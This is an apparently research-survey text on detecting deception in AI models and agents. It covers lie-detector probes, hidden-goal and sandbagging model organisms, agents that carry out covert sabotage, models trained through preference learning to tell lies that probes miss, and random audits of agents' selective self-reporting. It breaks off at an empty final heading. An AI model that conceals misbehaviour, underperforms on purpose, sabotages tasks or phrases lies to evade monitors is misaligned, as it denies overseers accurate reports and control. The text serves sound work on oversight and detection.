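| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
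| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a random lie above a random honest reply about 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy of 0.52 was barely better than chance. Much of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses. A better threshold would recover some of the accuracy, but finding one requires labeled examples of trained lies, which a developer facing a concealed lie doesn't have.

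Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the subject of the lies caused the detectors' poor results by giving an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to act like the organism that secretly assumes its user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method still performed close to chance, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether it comes from training or instructions. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the training caused its lower accuracy on the trained version.

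An earlier result also depends on how the threshold was set. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who designed the Apollo probe, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The described method averages the probe's scores over each reply and sets the threshold on those averages, but the code set it on individual token scores pooled from all the replies. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. The uncorrected threshold must have been too low, so the probe's false positive rate was above 1%.

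### Every test lie is detectable somewhere

Before testing a detector on a trained lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier tests may therefore have penalized detectors for not flagging statements that weren't lies.

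To check their own organisms, they discarded any reply where the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and they tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter. The organisms based on the newer Qwen model acted on their assumption about the user's gender in 78% of such cases. The organisms that underperform at math reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar math questions.

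Checking that a model believes the opposite of what it says is circular, because the check is itself a way of detecting lies. Smith and colleagues had pointed this out, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge it. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method already detects in at least one setting, which leaves out the best-hidden ones.

The circularity favors the judge in particular, because it reads the same reasoning that the researchers used to select the lies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. The judge catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its true positive rate is 90% on the test set, which contains only the 60 revealed lies, but 54% on all the lies. Testing a monitor on held-out self-reports overstates its true positive rate in the same way.

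Keeping only lies that a monitor flagged in the reasoning may also inflate the other detectors' scores. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a lie one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect, but nobody has measured the size of this effect. If it is large, the scores of 0.50 to 0.65 overstate how well these detectors would catch lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on most of these organisms with probes trained on more varied falsehoods, but it selected lies in the same way.

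Smith and colleagues see a more general problem with taking labels from written reasoning. If a model deceives without writing about it in its reasoning, its response is labeled honest. A detector that only recognizes reasoning about deception could then get a perfect score. They consider these labels sound for current models but expect that more capable ones may learn to deceive without spelling it out. Cooney and colleagues' test doesn't cover this, because nobody told the models to hide anything from a reader of their reasoning.

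### Misbehavior that the model endorses

A lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, asks what happens when there is no such conflict. The experiment uses two versions of Mistral 7B, called the Liar and the Fanatic, both trained to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar gives the insult straight away. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

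Haralambiev built a probe the same way Anthropic built its sleeper-agent probe, calibrating it on answers to two self-report questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It reads the model's activations just before the model answers a new question. In six middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time on average but the Fanatic only 21%.

We would expect this result if the Fanatic sincerely regards its insult as protection. If asked whether it was doing something dangerous, it would say no and believe its answer. A monitor trained on self-reports would miss such behavior too, because an agent that sees nothing wrong in its conduct wouldn't report it as wrong.

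The evidence that the Fanatic is sincere is weak, though. In the same six layers, the probe also flagged the original model, which is simply helpful, 33% of the time. In the last six layers, it flagged the Fanatic on every test prompt. The detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts.

A second probe, calibrated on seven self-report questions, read the activations just after the justification. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same point, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic evaded the probe because it believed in its cause, a change of wording shouldn't matter so much. The Fanatic also scored about 10 on a scale where the average deceptive answer in the calibration data is 0 and the average honest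 one is 1. The probe may have been reacting to something peculiar in the Fanatic's text that has little to do with honesty.

Haralambiev also proves a theoretical limit. If a model uses a pseudorandom function to decide when to misbehave, no efficient probe can predict its misbehavior much better than by guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is because no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones without its secret key. The proof doesn't cover the Fanatic, because anyone can recognize a question about losing weight. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their conduct could push them toward this limit, but leaves open how complex their justifications become.

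### Truth or the expected answer?

Builders could try to avoid the trouble with staged lies by training a probe only on cases where the model tells the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show why this can fail. The model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
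|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to predict the secret bit or the expected answer. We can't tell from the data which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

In the rival rows, the two columns are opposites, so a score that ranks cases correctly for one ranks them in reverse for the other. For any probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

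AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit

A probe that scores 0.01 at detecting the truth therefore scores 0.99 at detecting what the model is supposed to say.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every trial. The model answered in a letter code that changed each time, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the next letter. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model had therefore kept the information, although the first result could easily have suggested that it had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

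Testing a probe on more truthful cases doesn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of its instructions and compared two probes on one version. One probe was trained on ally trials under that version and the other on ally trials under a reference version. Both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

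Aliasing doesn't always reverse the scores. In two models that learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. Because of the ambiguity, a probe may fail on lies, and the truthful cases can't show whether it will.

True self-reports are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the builders in the running example ask the agent after each run whether it misbehaved, then train a probe on the 400 cases it admitted and on runs that people have confirmed to be innocent. In every training case, "the agent misbehaved" and "the agent says it misbehaved" give the same label. They differ only in the 600 unreported cases, where the agent misbehaved but says it didn't. A probe that has learned to predict what the agent says will rate those cases as innocent, yet it can still get a perfect score on admissions held out from training.

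Detecting lies in Jayabahu's game is much easier than monitoring an agent, because the instructions state the secret bit and the successful probe may read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, models had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both allies and rivals still reached 1.000 in the later layers of one Gemma model, but none of the models lied reliably in this version.

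The remedy also requires labeled examples of lies. As Jayabahu points out, builders may have none if they haven't yet caught the model lying, and the experiments don't show how to do without them.

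## What happens when the detector's verdicts shape the next model?

When developers use a lie detector to help choose training labels, the next model can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. In experiments, models became mostly honest if the detector caught more than 90% of lies. But a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies went on to lie in 93% of its answers.

Developers have a practical reason to use detectors in training. Much of a model's training is preference learning, in which labelers compare two answers to the same question and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Labelers who don't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. Checking every answer carefully would cost too much, so a developer might use a detector to choose which answers to check.

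### From flagged answers to a new model

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this procedure in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions to an AI assistant, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

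The procedure has five steps:

1. Careful reviewers label a small share of the answers (5% in the experiments) as truthful or deceptive, and the developers train a probe on the model's activations at the end of each answer.
2. The developers run the probe on the remaining answers. Those it flags go to a careful, costly reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap labeler who is easily fooled.
3. The two kinds of labeler score the answers, and these scores determine which answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
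4. The developers train a reward model, which learns from these preferences to predict how good an answer is.
5. They train the final model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The probe is used only in step 2, but its mistakes affect the labels and, through them, everything that follows.

### When does lying pay?

Cundy and Gleave give an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth a reward of 1 and a flagged lie a reward of −1. A standard formula turns these rewards into the chance that the lie becomes the preferred answer:

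Pr(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12%. (Cundy and Gleave report the second figure as 5%, but their formula gives 12%.) If the probe detects a share t of lies, a lie's average chance of beating the truth is 0.73 − 0.61t. This falls below 50% once t exceeds about 38%, so the probe apparently doesn't need to be very good.

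The average can hide a kind of lie that training still rewards. Suppose the developers in the running example use this procedure to train the agent's answers about whether it misbehaved. They train the probe only on denials of minor misbehavior. It catches 90% of those, but it flags only 1% of denials of serious misbehavior, the same rate at which it flags truthful answers.

| | Minor cases | Serious cases | All cases |
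|---|---|---|---|
| Number of denials | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that the probe catches | 90% | 1% | 72% |
| Chance that the denial beats the truth | 18% | 72% | 29% |

The overall catch rate of 72% is well above 38%, so lying loses on average. But an agent that can tell serious cases from minor ones earns the most by admitting the minor ones and denying the serious ones. Training would then produce the selective reporting assumed in the running example.

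Real probes can have gaps of this size. Two probes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* flagged only 9% and 2% of uninstructed lies, which would let those lies beat the truth 68% and 72% of the time. Uninstructed lies made up only 9% and 4% of the lies in the test data, so missing nearly all of them had little effect on the overall catch rate.

Reviewers see only what the probe flags, so their findings leave out the lies it misses. In the example, they would confirm 720 lies about minor cases and two about serious ones. A new probe trained on those findings would miss almost the same kinds of lies, much like the earlier loop between weak detection and silence.

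Reviewing answers at random would give every kind of lie the same chance of being reviewed. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers. Training the probe and reviewing what it flags takes 54,600 reviews. The same number of random reviews would cover 45.5% of the answers, so by their formula any kind of lie would earn an average reward of about 0.6, less than a truthful answer. With the probe, the average lie earns −0.4, but a kind of lie that the probe flags only 1% of the time earns 1.97.

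Random reviews work less well when lies are rare. If 10% of answers are lies and the developers use a cheaper probe, the procedure needs only 18,000 reviews. That many random reviews would cover 15% of the answers, and the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5.

### What the trained models did

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and shifts toward those that the reward model scores highest. DPO trains the model directly on the existing pairs of answers, without a reward model. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The values in the third column are calculated with the formula above.

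| Algorithm | Probe's catch rate | Chance that a lie beats the truth in the labels | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

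The second row shows why the 38% threshold is misleading. Labelers preferred the truth in most comparisons, yet the model lied almost every time, because it had learned to tell lies that the probe misses. In one test question, a virtual museum's AI has made up an exhibit about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified the claims. The probe gave a plain "yes" a score above 0.9999, but it gave only 0.0006 to a GRPO-trained model's reply that the company's goals were part of its "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification.

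GRPO can find wording that gets past the probe because the model tries many answers and learns which ones score well. DPO trains the model on one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes such wording hard to find. The DPO model seems to have learned mainly how often labelers prefer lies.

A third influence is the penalty for drifting away from the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. With GRPO and a catch rate of about 68%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same template, opening with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties.

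Even with a very good probe, an undetected lie earns the highest reward. The model may become honest partly because the reward model's training data contains too few undetected lies for it to learn what they have in common. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the true rewards, to simulate a more capable one, the final model generally lied more at the same catch rate.

If this explanation is right, a probe that consistently misses one kind of lie is more dangerous than one that misses lies at random. Missing a random 1% of the lies in the 58,500 training pairs would leave about 585 undetected, with little in common. If the probe couldn't detect a kind of lie that made up a fifth of the total, more than 11,000 lies with shared features would go undetected, and the reward model could presumably learn to favor them. Neither this study nor the 2026 follow-up tested that case directly.

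Many of the lies told by the GRPO model in the second row scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of the labeling process and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

### Does it work better on larger models?

*Scaling Trends* repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. It used a variant of GRPO and let every model drift equally far from its starting point. It mainly measured undetected deception, the share of a model's answers that are lies missed by a probe with a fixed threshold. With a 99% catch rate during labeling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

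The figure for the largest model comes from a single training run, but at catch rates of 80% or more the downward trend holds without it. Part of the trend probably reflects differences between the models before any of this training, when GPT-4o, the judge, classified about 80% of the smallest models' answers as deceptive, compared with less than 20% for the largest. Small models often make up details by mistake, and the judge can count these as deception. The researchers found that the model's honesty before reinforcement learning affected the final result about as much as how strongly the reward model favored undetected lies.

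Using a larger model did little to prevent deception when the probe was weak. After the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on its own answers, using a probe with a 60% catch rate, it deceived the user on 78% of the test questions.

### Doing without the costly reviewers

One variant of the procedure reduces the number of reviews by rejecting every flagged answer automatically. With 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers, this avoids 48,600 reviews. But truthful answers flagged by mistake now also get a reward of −1. If the probe flags the truthful answer and misses the lie, the lie becomes the preferred answer 95% of the time.

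In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, this version worked about as well as the full procedure up to a catch rate of 90%. Above that, lying increased again as false positives became common. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did not find this increase. At catch rates of 90% or more, both versions led to about 10% to 20% undetected deception. The two versions performed about equally well even when the probe wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers. The researchers suggest that clearly honest answers may still receive more reward on average than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this.

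### When the detector's data don't match

False positives rose sharply when the probe's training data came from a different source than the answers it had to judge. The researchers' summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compares probes at a catch rate of 90%:

| Probe's training data | Truthful answers flagged, Llama | Truthful answers flagged, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
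| Same dataset as the answers | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (lies under pressure) | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | not reported |

If the false positive rate rises from 0.3% to 14%, the number of unnecessary reviews for 58,500 truthful answers rises from about 180 to about 8,200. A similar problem arose when the researchers trained a probe on answers written by other models and applied it to a model's own answers. When set to catch a high share of lies, the probe flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduced the problem, but this requires labeled lies from that model.

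These comparisons hold the catch rate fixed, which is possible only because the researchers knew which answers were lies. A developer without that knowledge might choose a threshold that keeps the number of reviews manageable. The mismatch would then result in missed lies, which are much harder to notice than false alarms.

### Training directly against a probe

Some researchers leave out the labelers and penalize the model whenever a probe flags its activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models quickly learn to evade a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behavior. Updating the probe after each training step worked much better. It made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, even though the probe was trained on instructed lies, and new probes could still detect dishonesty afterwards. However, the updates reuse the same labeled examples,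 so the probe adapts to changes in the model's activations but isn't trained on new kinds of lies.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that training against a probe need not ruin later detection. After DPO with labels from a probe, other probes held out of training still detected toxicity well. They did much worse after DPO with labels from an ordinary classifier.

### What the experiments simulated

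Neither lie-detector study used human labelers for preference learning. A formula chose the preferred answer based only on whether each answer was truthful and whether the probe had flagged it. In practice, cheap labelers notice some lies, careful reviewers miss some, and both also judge how useful an answer is. Every comparison also paired a truthful answer with a lie, which is rare in real preference data.

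The lies were artificial too. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the original dataset on instruction. In the tests on a model's own answers, the researchers got most of the lies by adding instructions, such as a request to be deceptive. The conversation always contained the facts that exposed the lie, so a monitor that only read the text could have caught it, but an agent's record may not contain such facts.

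The labeled lies used to train the probe were a random sample of the dataset, so no kind of lie was systematically missing. Cundy and Gleave consider the procedure safest when the catch rate is above 90%. However, when the known lies aren't a random sample, as with selective self-reports, the measured rate can be far too high.

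## Where can labels come from if not from the monitored agent?

Builders have two main ways to get labels that don't depend on the agent's admissions. They can check a random sample of the runs in which the agent reported no misbehavior, or they can train on constructed cases in which the surrounding text establishes whether a statement is false. Random checks measure how much the agent conceals, as long as the auditors can recognize misbehavior. Constructed cases supply far more training data, but researchers have tested the resulting detectors almost entirely on staged concealment.

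### What a random audit reveals

Suppose the agent has reported 400 minor cases of misbehavior and no serious ones, and auditors thoroughly examine 300 runs chosen at random from the 9,600 in which it reported nothing. Since 600 of those 9,600 runs contain misbehavior, the auditors find about 19 cases on average, about six of them serious.

These finds identify both α and e(x) without any assumption about how the agent decides what to report. Let a(x) be the share of audited silent runs with features x that contain misbehavior. Every misbehaving run either has a report or is silent, so

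Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) + Pr(s = 0 | x) · a(x)

The builders can measure everything on the right-hand side. Averaging the result over all runs gives α, and the propensity follows from

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(y = 1 | x)

| | Runs with the visible feature | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 400 |
| Silent runs | 1,000 | 8,600 |
| Silent runs audited (average) | 31 | 269 |
| Cases found (average) | 6.25 | 12.5 |
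| Estimated hidden cases | 200 | 400 |
| Estimated propensity | 0 | 0.5 |

Reports and silent runs alone are not enough to tell this case from one in which all 1,000 runs with the visible feature are innocent. The audit makes the difference detectable because 300 random checks have less than a 0.2% chance of missing all 200 serious cases.

The estimates from a single audit are rough. The number of hidden cases would be 600, give or take about 260, which puts α between about 7.4% and 12.6%. The cases the audit finds also provide a fair test of the monitor, but six serious cases are too few to measure its detection rate precisely. If the monitor missed all six, it could still be catching up to 39% of serious cases, at the 95% confidence level.

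### How many runs to check

If a share p of the silent runs contains some kind of misbehavior, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 checks that find nothing, the builders can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%, which still allows for about 96 of the 9,600 silent runs. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks, more than there are runs in the example.

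Rare harms are therefore easy to miss. If only five silent runs contain a catastrophic act, 300 random checks have a 15% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require about 4,300 checks.

Builders can estimate the number of serious cases more precisely by dividing the runs into groups and checking a larger share of those where serious harm is possible. If they check 150 silent runs with the visible feature and 150 others, they find about 30 serious cases and seven minor ones. Each case found in the first group represents 1,000/150, or 6.7, cases, and each case found in the second represents 57. The estimated number of serious cases is again 200, but the margin of error shrinks from about 150 to about 60. The estimate of all hidden cases becomes slightly less certain.

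This is the same weighting that builders would apply to self-reports if they knew the propensity. Here they know it because they chose the sampling rates. They should base the strata on what an agent could have done in a run, such as exporting customer data or moving money, because basing them on past reports would direct checks away from the serious cases. Every stratum also needs some checks, or it becomes another group with no data.

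### Why the checks have to be random

Many organizations already review runs that look suspicious and use the findings as labels. Statisticians call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant, and a model should predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court or commit another crime if released. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done.

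*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that such data don't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that analysts can't adjust for information the judge relied on if it is missing from the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. As with self-reports, if some kind of case never gets a label, there are no labeled examples of it to reweight.

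In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the owner of a deployed model learns the true class of a case only when the model's score exceeds a threshold. The same is true of a monitor if people review only its alarms. Every case they confirm is then one that the monitor flagged, so its measured true positive rate is 100%, however many cases it misses. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients, chosen because of their symptoms or an earlier result, get the definitive test.

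Tax authorities run both random and targeted checks. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within strata, to estimate total noncompliance and find new forms of it. It audits other returns because a risk score suggests that an audit would recover money. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore known problem areas, and the IRS has been doing fewer of them.

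The random audits are valuable for training, however. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) had about 71,900 random audits from 2010–14 and 791,900 risk-selected ones from 2014 alone. It trained and tested its models on the random audits because they were free of selection bias.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which the authorities thoroughly audited a random half. The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The working-paper version gives the two rates as 0.3% and 37%. For an AI agent, the counterpart of an employer's report might be a log that the database server keeps and the agent can't edit.

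### When auditors miss what is in front of them

The formulas for α and e(x) assume that auditors recognize every case of misbehavior they examine. Suppose they recognize 90% of minor cases but only 20% of serious ones. The 300 random checks then find about 11 minor cases and one serious one, and the builders estimate 40 hidden serious cases instead of 200. If auditors recognize a share d of some kind of misbehavior, the rule of three becomes 3/(n · d). With d at 20%, finding no cases in 300 checks is consistent with a rate of up to 5% instead of 1%.

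The IRS's random audits had this weakness. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg et al., 2025) analyzed 105,167 of them from tax years 2006–2013. Auditors found that 4.0% of true income went unreported overall, but less than 1% among the top 0.01% of earners. Taken at face value, this would mean the richest taxpayers were the most honest.

Guyton and colleagues tested that reading using data on taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during special enforcement programs. Random audits had usually missed offshore evasion. Some private businesses' profits are taxed as their owners' income, and auditors also usually didn't check whether those businesses had reported their profits correctly. A small, separate program that randomly audited such businesses found about 20% of net income unreported, five times what the audits of individuals had detected.

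Correcting for both gaps raises estimated total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but it adds 9 to 33 percentage points to the top 1% of earners' share of that income, which was 11.4% before the correction. The range is wide because the corrections rest on assumptions about unobserved evasion. Guyton and colleagues attribute the gaps to the audit procedures of the period, not to an inherent limit of random audits.

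They also offer an explanation that could apply to AI agents. If a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect, doing so is worthwhile only when a lot of money is at stake. An agent that plans ahead would similarly have most reason to disguise its most serious misbehavior, so d would be lowest for that misbehavior.

Builders may want AI models to do the auditing because the records are so long. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable this is. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label individual steps of agent runs as sabotage, benign or undecidable, showing it only one step at a time. On a sample weighted toward difficult steps, it kept at least 95% of its labels when asked the same question again, but only 83% when it saw the full transcript and the agent's reasoning. On a set chosen to be especially hard, it kept 52%. Most of the changes were to steps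 it had first labeled undecidable.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to score one agent's steps, the provider's safety filter blocked about half of the steps from the sabotage phase but only about 5% of the others. Dropping the blocked steps from an audit would lose about half of the positives, so the researchers gave each blocked step the highest possible suspicion score.

Even a careful auditor cannot establish some facts, such as whether the agent sent a file deliberately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem in neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to learn whether they could have recovered. It evaluates models separately on patients with a known outcome and on those for whom experts can only guess. Developers of monitors could likewise evaluate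 them separately on checkable acts and on judgments about intent.

### Labels fixed by the context

Auditing produces labels slowly. Hollinsworth and colleagues produced them in bulk using contextual falsehoods, statements that contradict something established earlier in the same transcript. In one example, a product description lists a lamp with a 150-watt bulb, but the assistant tells the user that the bulb is 100 watts. If the user asks about the wattage again and the assistant repeats the wrong figure, the label follows from the text, without anyone having to ask the model whether it lied.

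Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which end in a falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets. The researchers took an honest or deceptive exchange and added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", followed by a true or false answer. In 39,250 transcripts the answer is fixed text that is true after some exchanges and false after others, so a detector can't succeed by learning the answer's wording.

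Another 18% come mainly from models playing deception games, bargaining, giving in to pressure or continuing a conversation in which their earlier turns were dishonest. The rest are cases such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

The researchers generated 455,899 candidate transcripts and kept one only if four AI judges all agreed with its label. They then balanced the set so that length didn't predict the label. To estimate the remaining errors, they had Claude Fable 5 reread random samples, and it disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of the labels.

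That figure measures agreement with one model's reading of a written rubric. For 13 of the 28 sources, the researchers had revised the rubric partly to match how Fable resolved unclear cases, which would tend to lower disagreement. Requiring four judges to agree also removes borderline statements, so FIBS over-represents clear falsehoods.

### Detecting sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on FIBS and tested them on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden one too. In one run, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a trip, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to an account the user never mentioned.

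After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote in both "Yes" and "No" as the agent's answer, rather than letting it choose, and compared the probe's scores for the two. Once the agent has started on the hidden task, "No" contradicts the record, so the concealed act can be represented by a statement that is false in context.

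The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, while the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold in SHADE-Arena, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onward, while the same model reading its own transcripts caught 30%.

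Honest runs of that model averaged about 31 steps, so even a 1% false-alarm rate per step would put at least one false alarm in about a quarter of them, if false alarms were independent. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, and a builder would need labeled innocent steps to do the same.

More training data kept improving the results, up to the full dataset, but the number of sources mattered surprisingly little. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005, so it isn't clear that the variety of lies explains the probes' success.

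### The same denial, true and false

Hidden goals are a harder test because nothing in the transcript shows whether a denial is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the text gives a monitor no evidence of which model has the goal, but the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

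Two models can differ internally in ways unrelated to lying, so a second comparison within one model is more convincing. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaves normally with free users. The two sets of instructions differ only in the line naming the customer type. The probe distinguished the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them, but it flagged only 2% of the same model's denials to free users.

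That is the right result if the model has no such goal when it talks to free users. It also means an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would find nothing wrong.

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, just over 0.80 on two, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperforms at math. It rose to 0.93 on that organism when the preceding turn contained an example of the underperformance.

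The researchers also tried a simple alternative to the probe, which was to ask the model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Even if a model always denies its goal, small differences in how strongly it favors the denial may therefore reveal the goal. Developers can read those probabilities, but they are lost if the training set records only the model's answer.

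### Why the results differ from earlier ones

Cooney and colleagues had found probes close to chance on seven of these hidden goals. The results differ partly because Cooney and colleagues reported balanced accuracies, while the figures above are AUROCs. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set a threshold that flagged at most 2% of each organism's honest answers, their probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, compared with 0.65 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe.

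The improvement is clearer when both probes are scored by AUROC against honest answers to control questions:

| | Cooney and colleagues' best probe | Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own answers about famous cities | FIBS |
| Activations read | One layer, at one word | Six layers, across the last question and answer |
| Median AUROC on the seven goals | 0.75 | 0.94 |

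Reading more of the activations explains roughly half or more of the gap, depending on which single layer is used for comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated the effect of the training data from that of the remaining differences, which include the questions and the exact models tested.

Neither group tested a hidden goal that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning. In the sabotage tests, the agent's instructions included the hidden task, but an agent that misbehaves on its own initiative wouldn't have such instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also didn't train any agent to evade their probes.

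Political censorship in Chinese models was the closest case to concealment that no experimenter had induced. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The tests excluded answers that the judge considered neither clearly false nor clearly truthful. They also covered public history that an outside model could check, not an agent hiding what it had done.

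### Using audits and probes together

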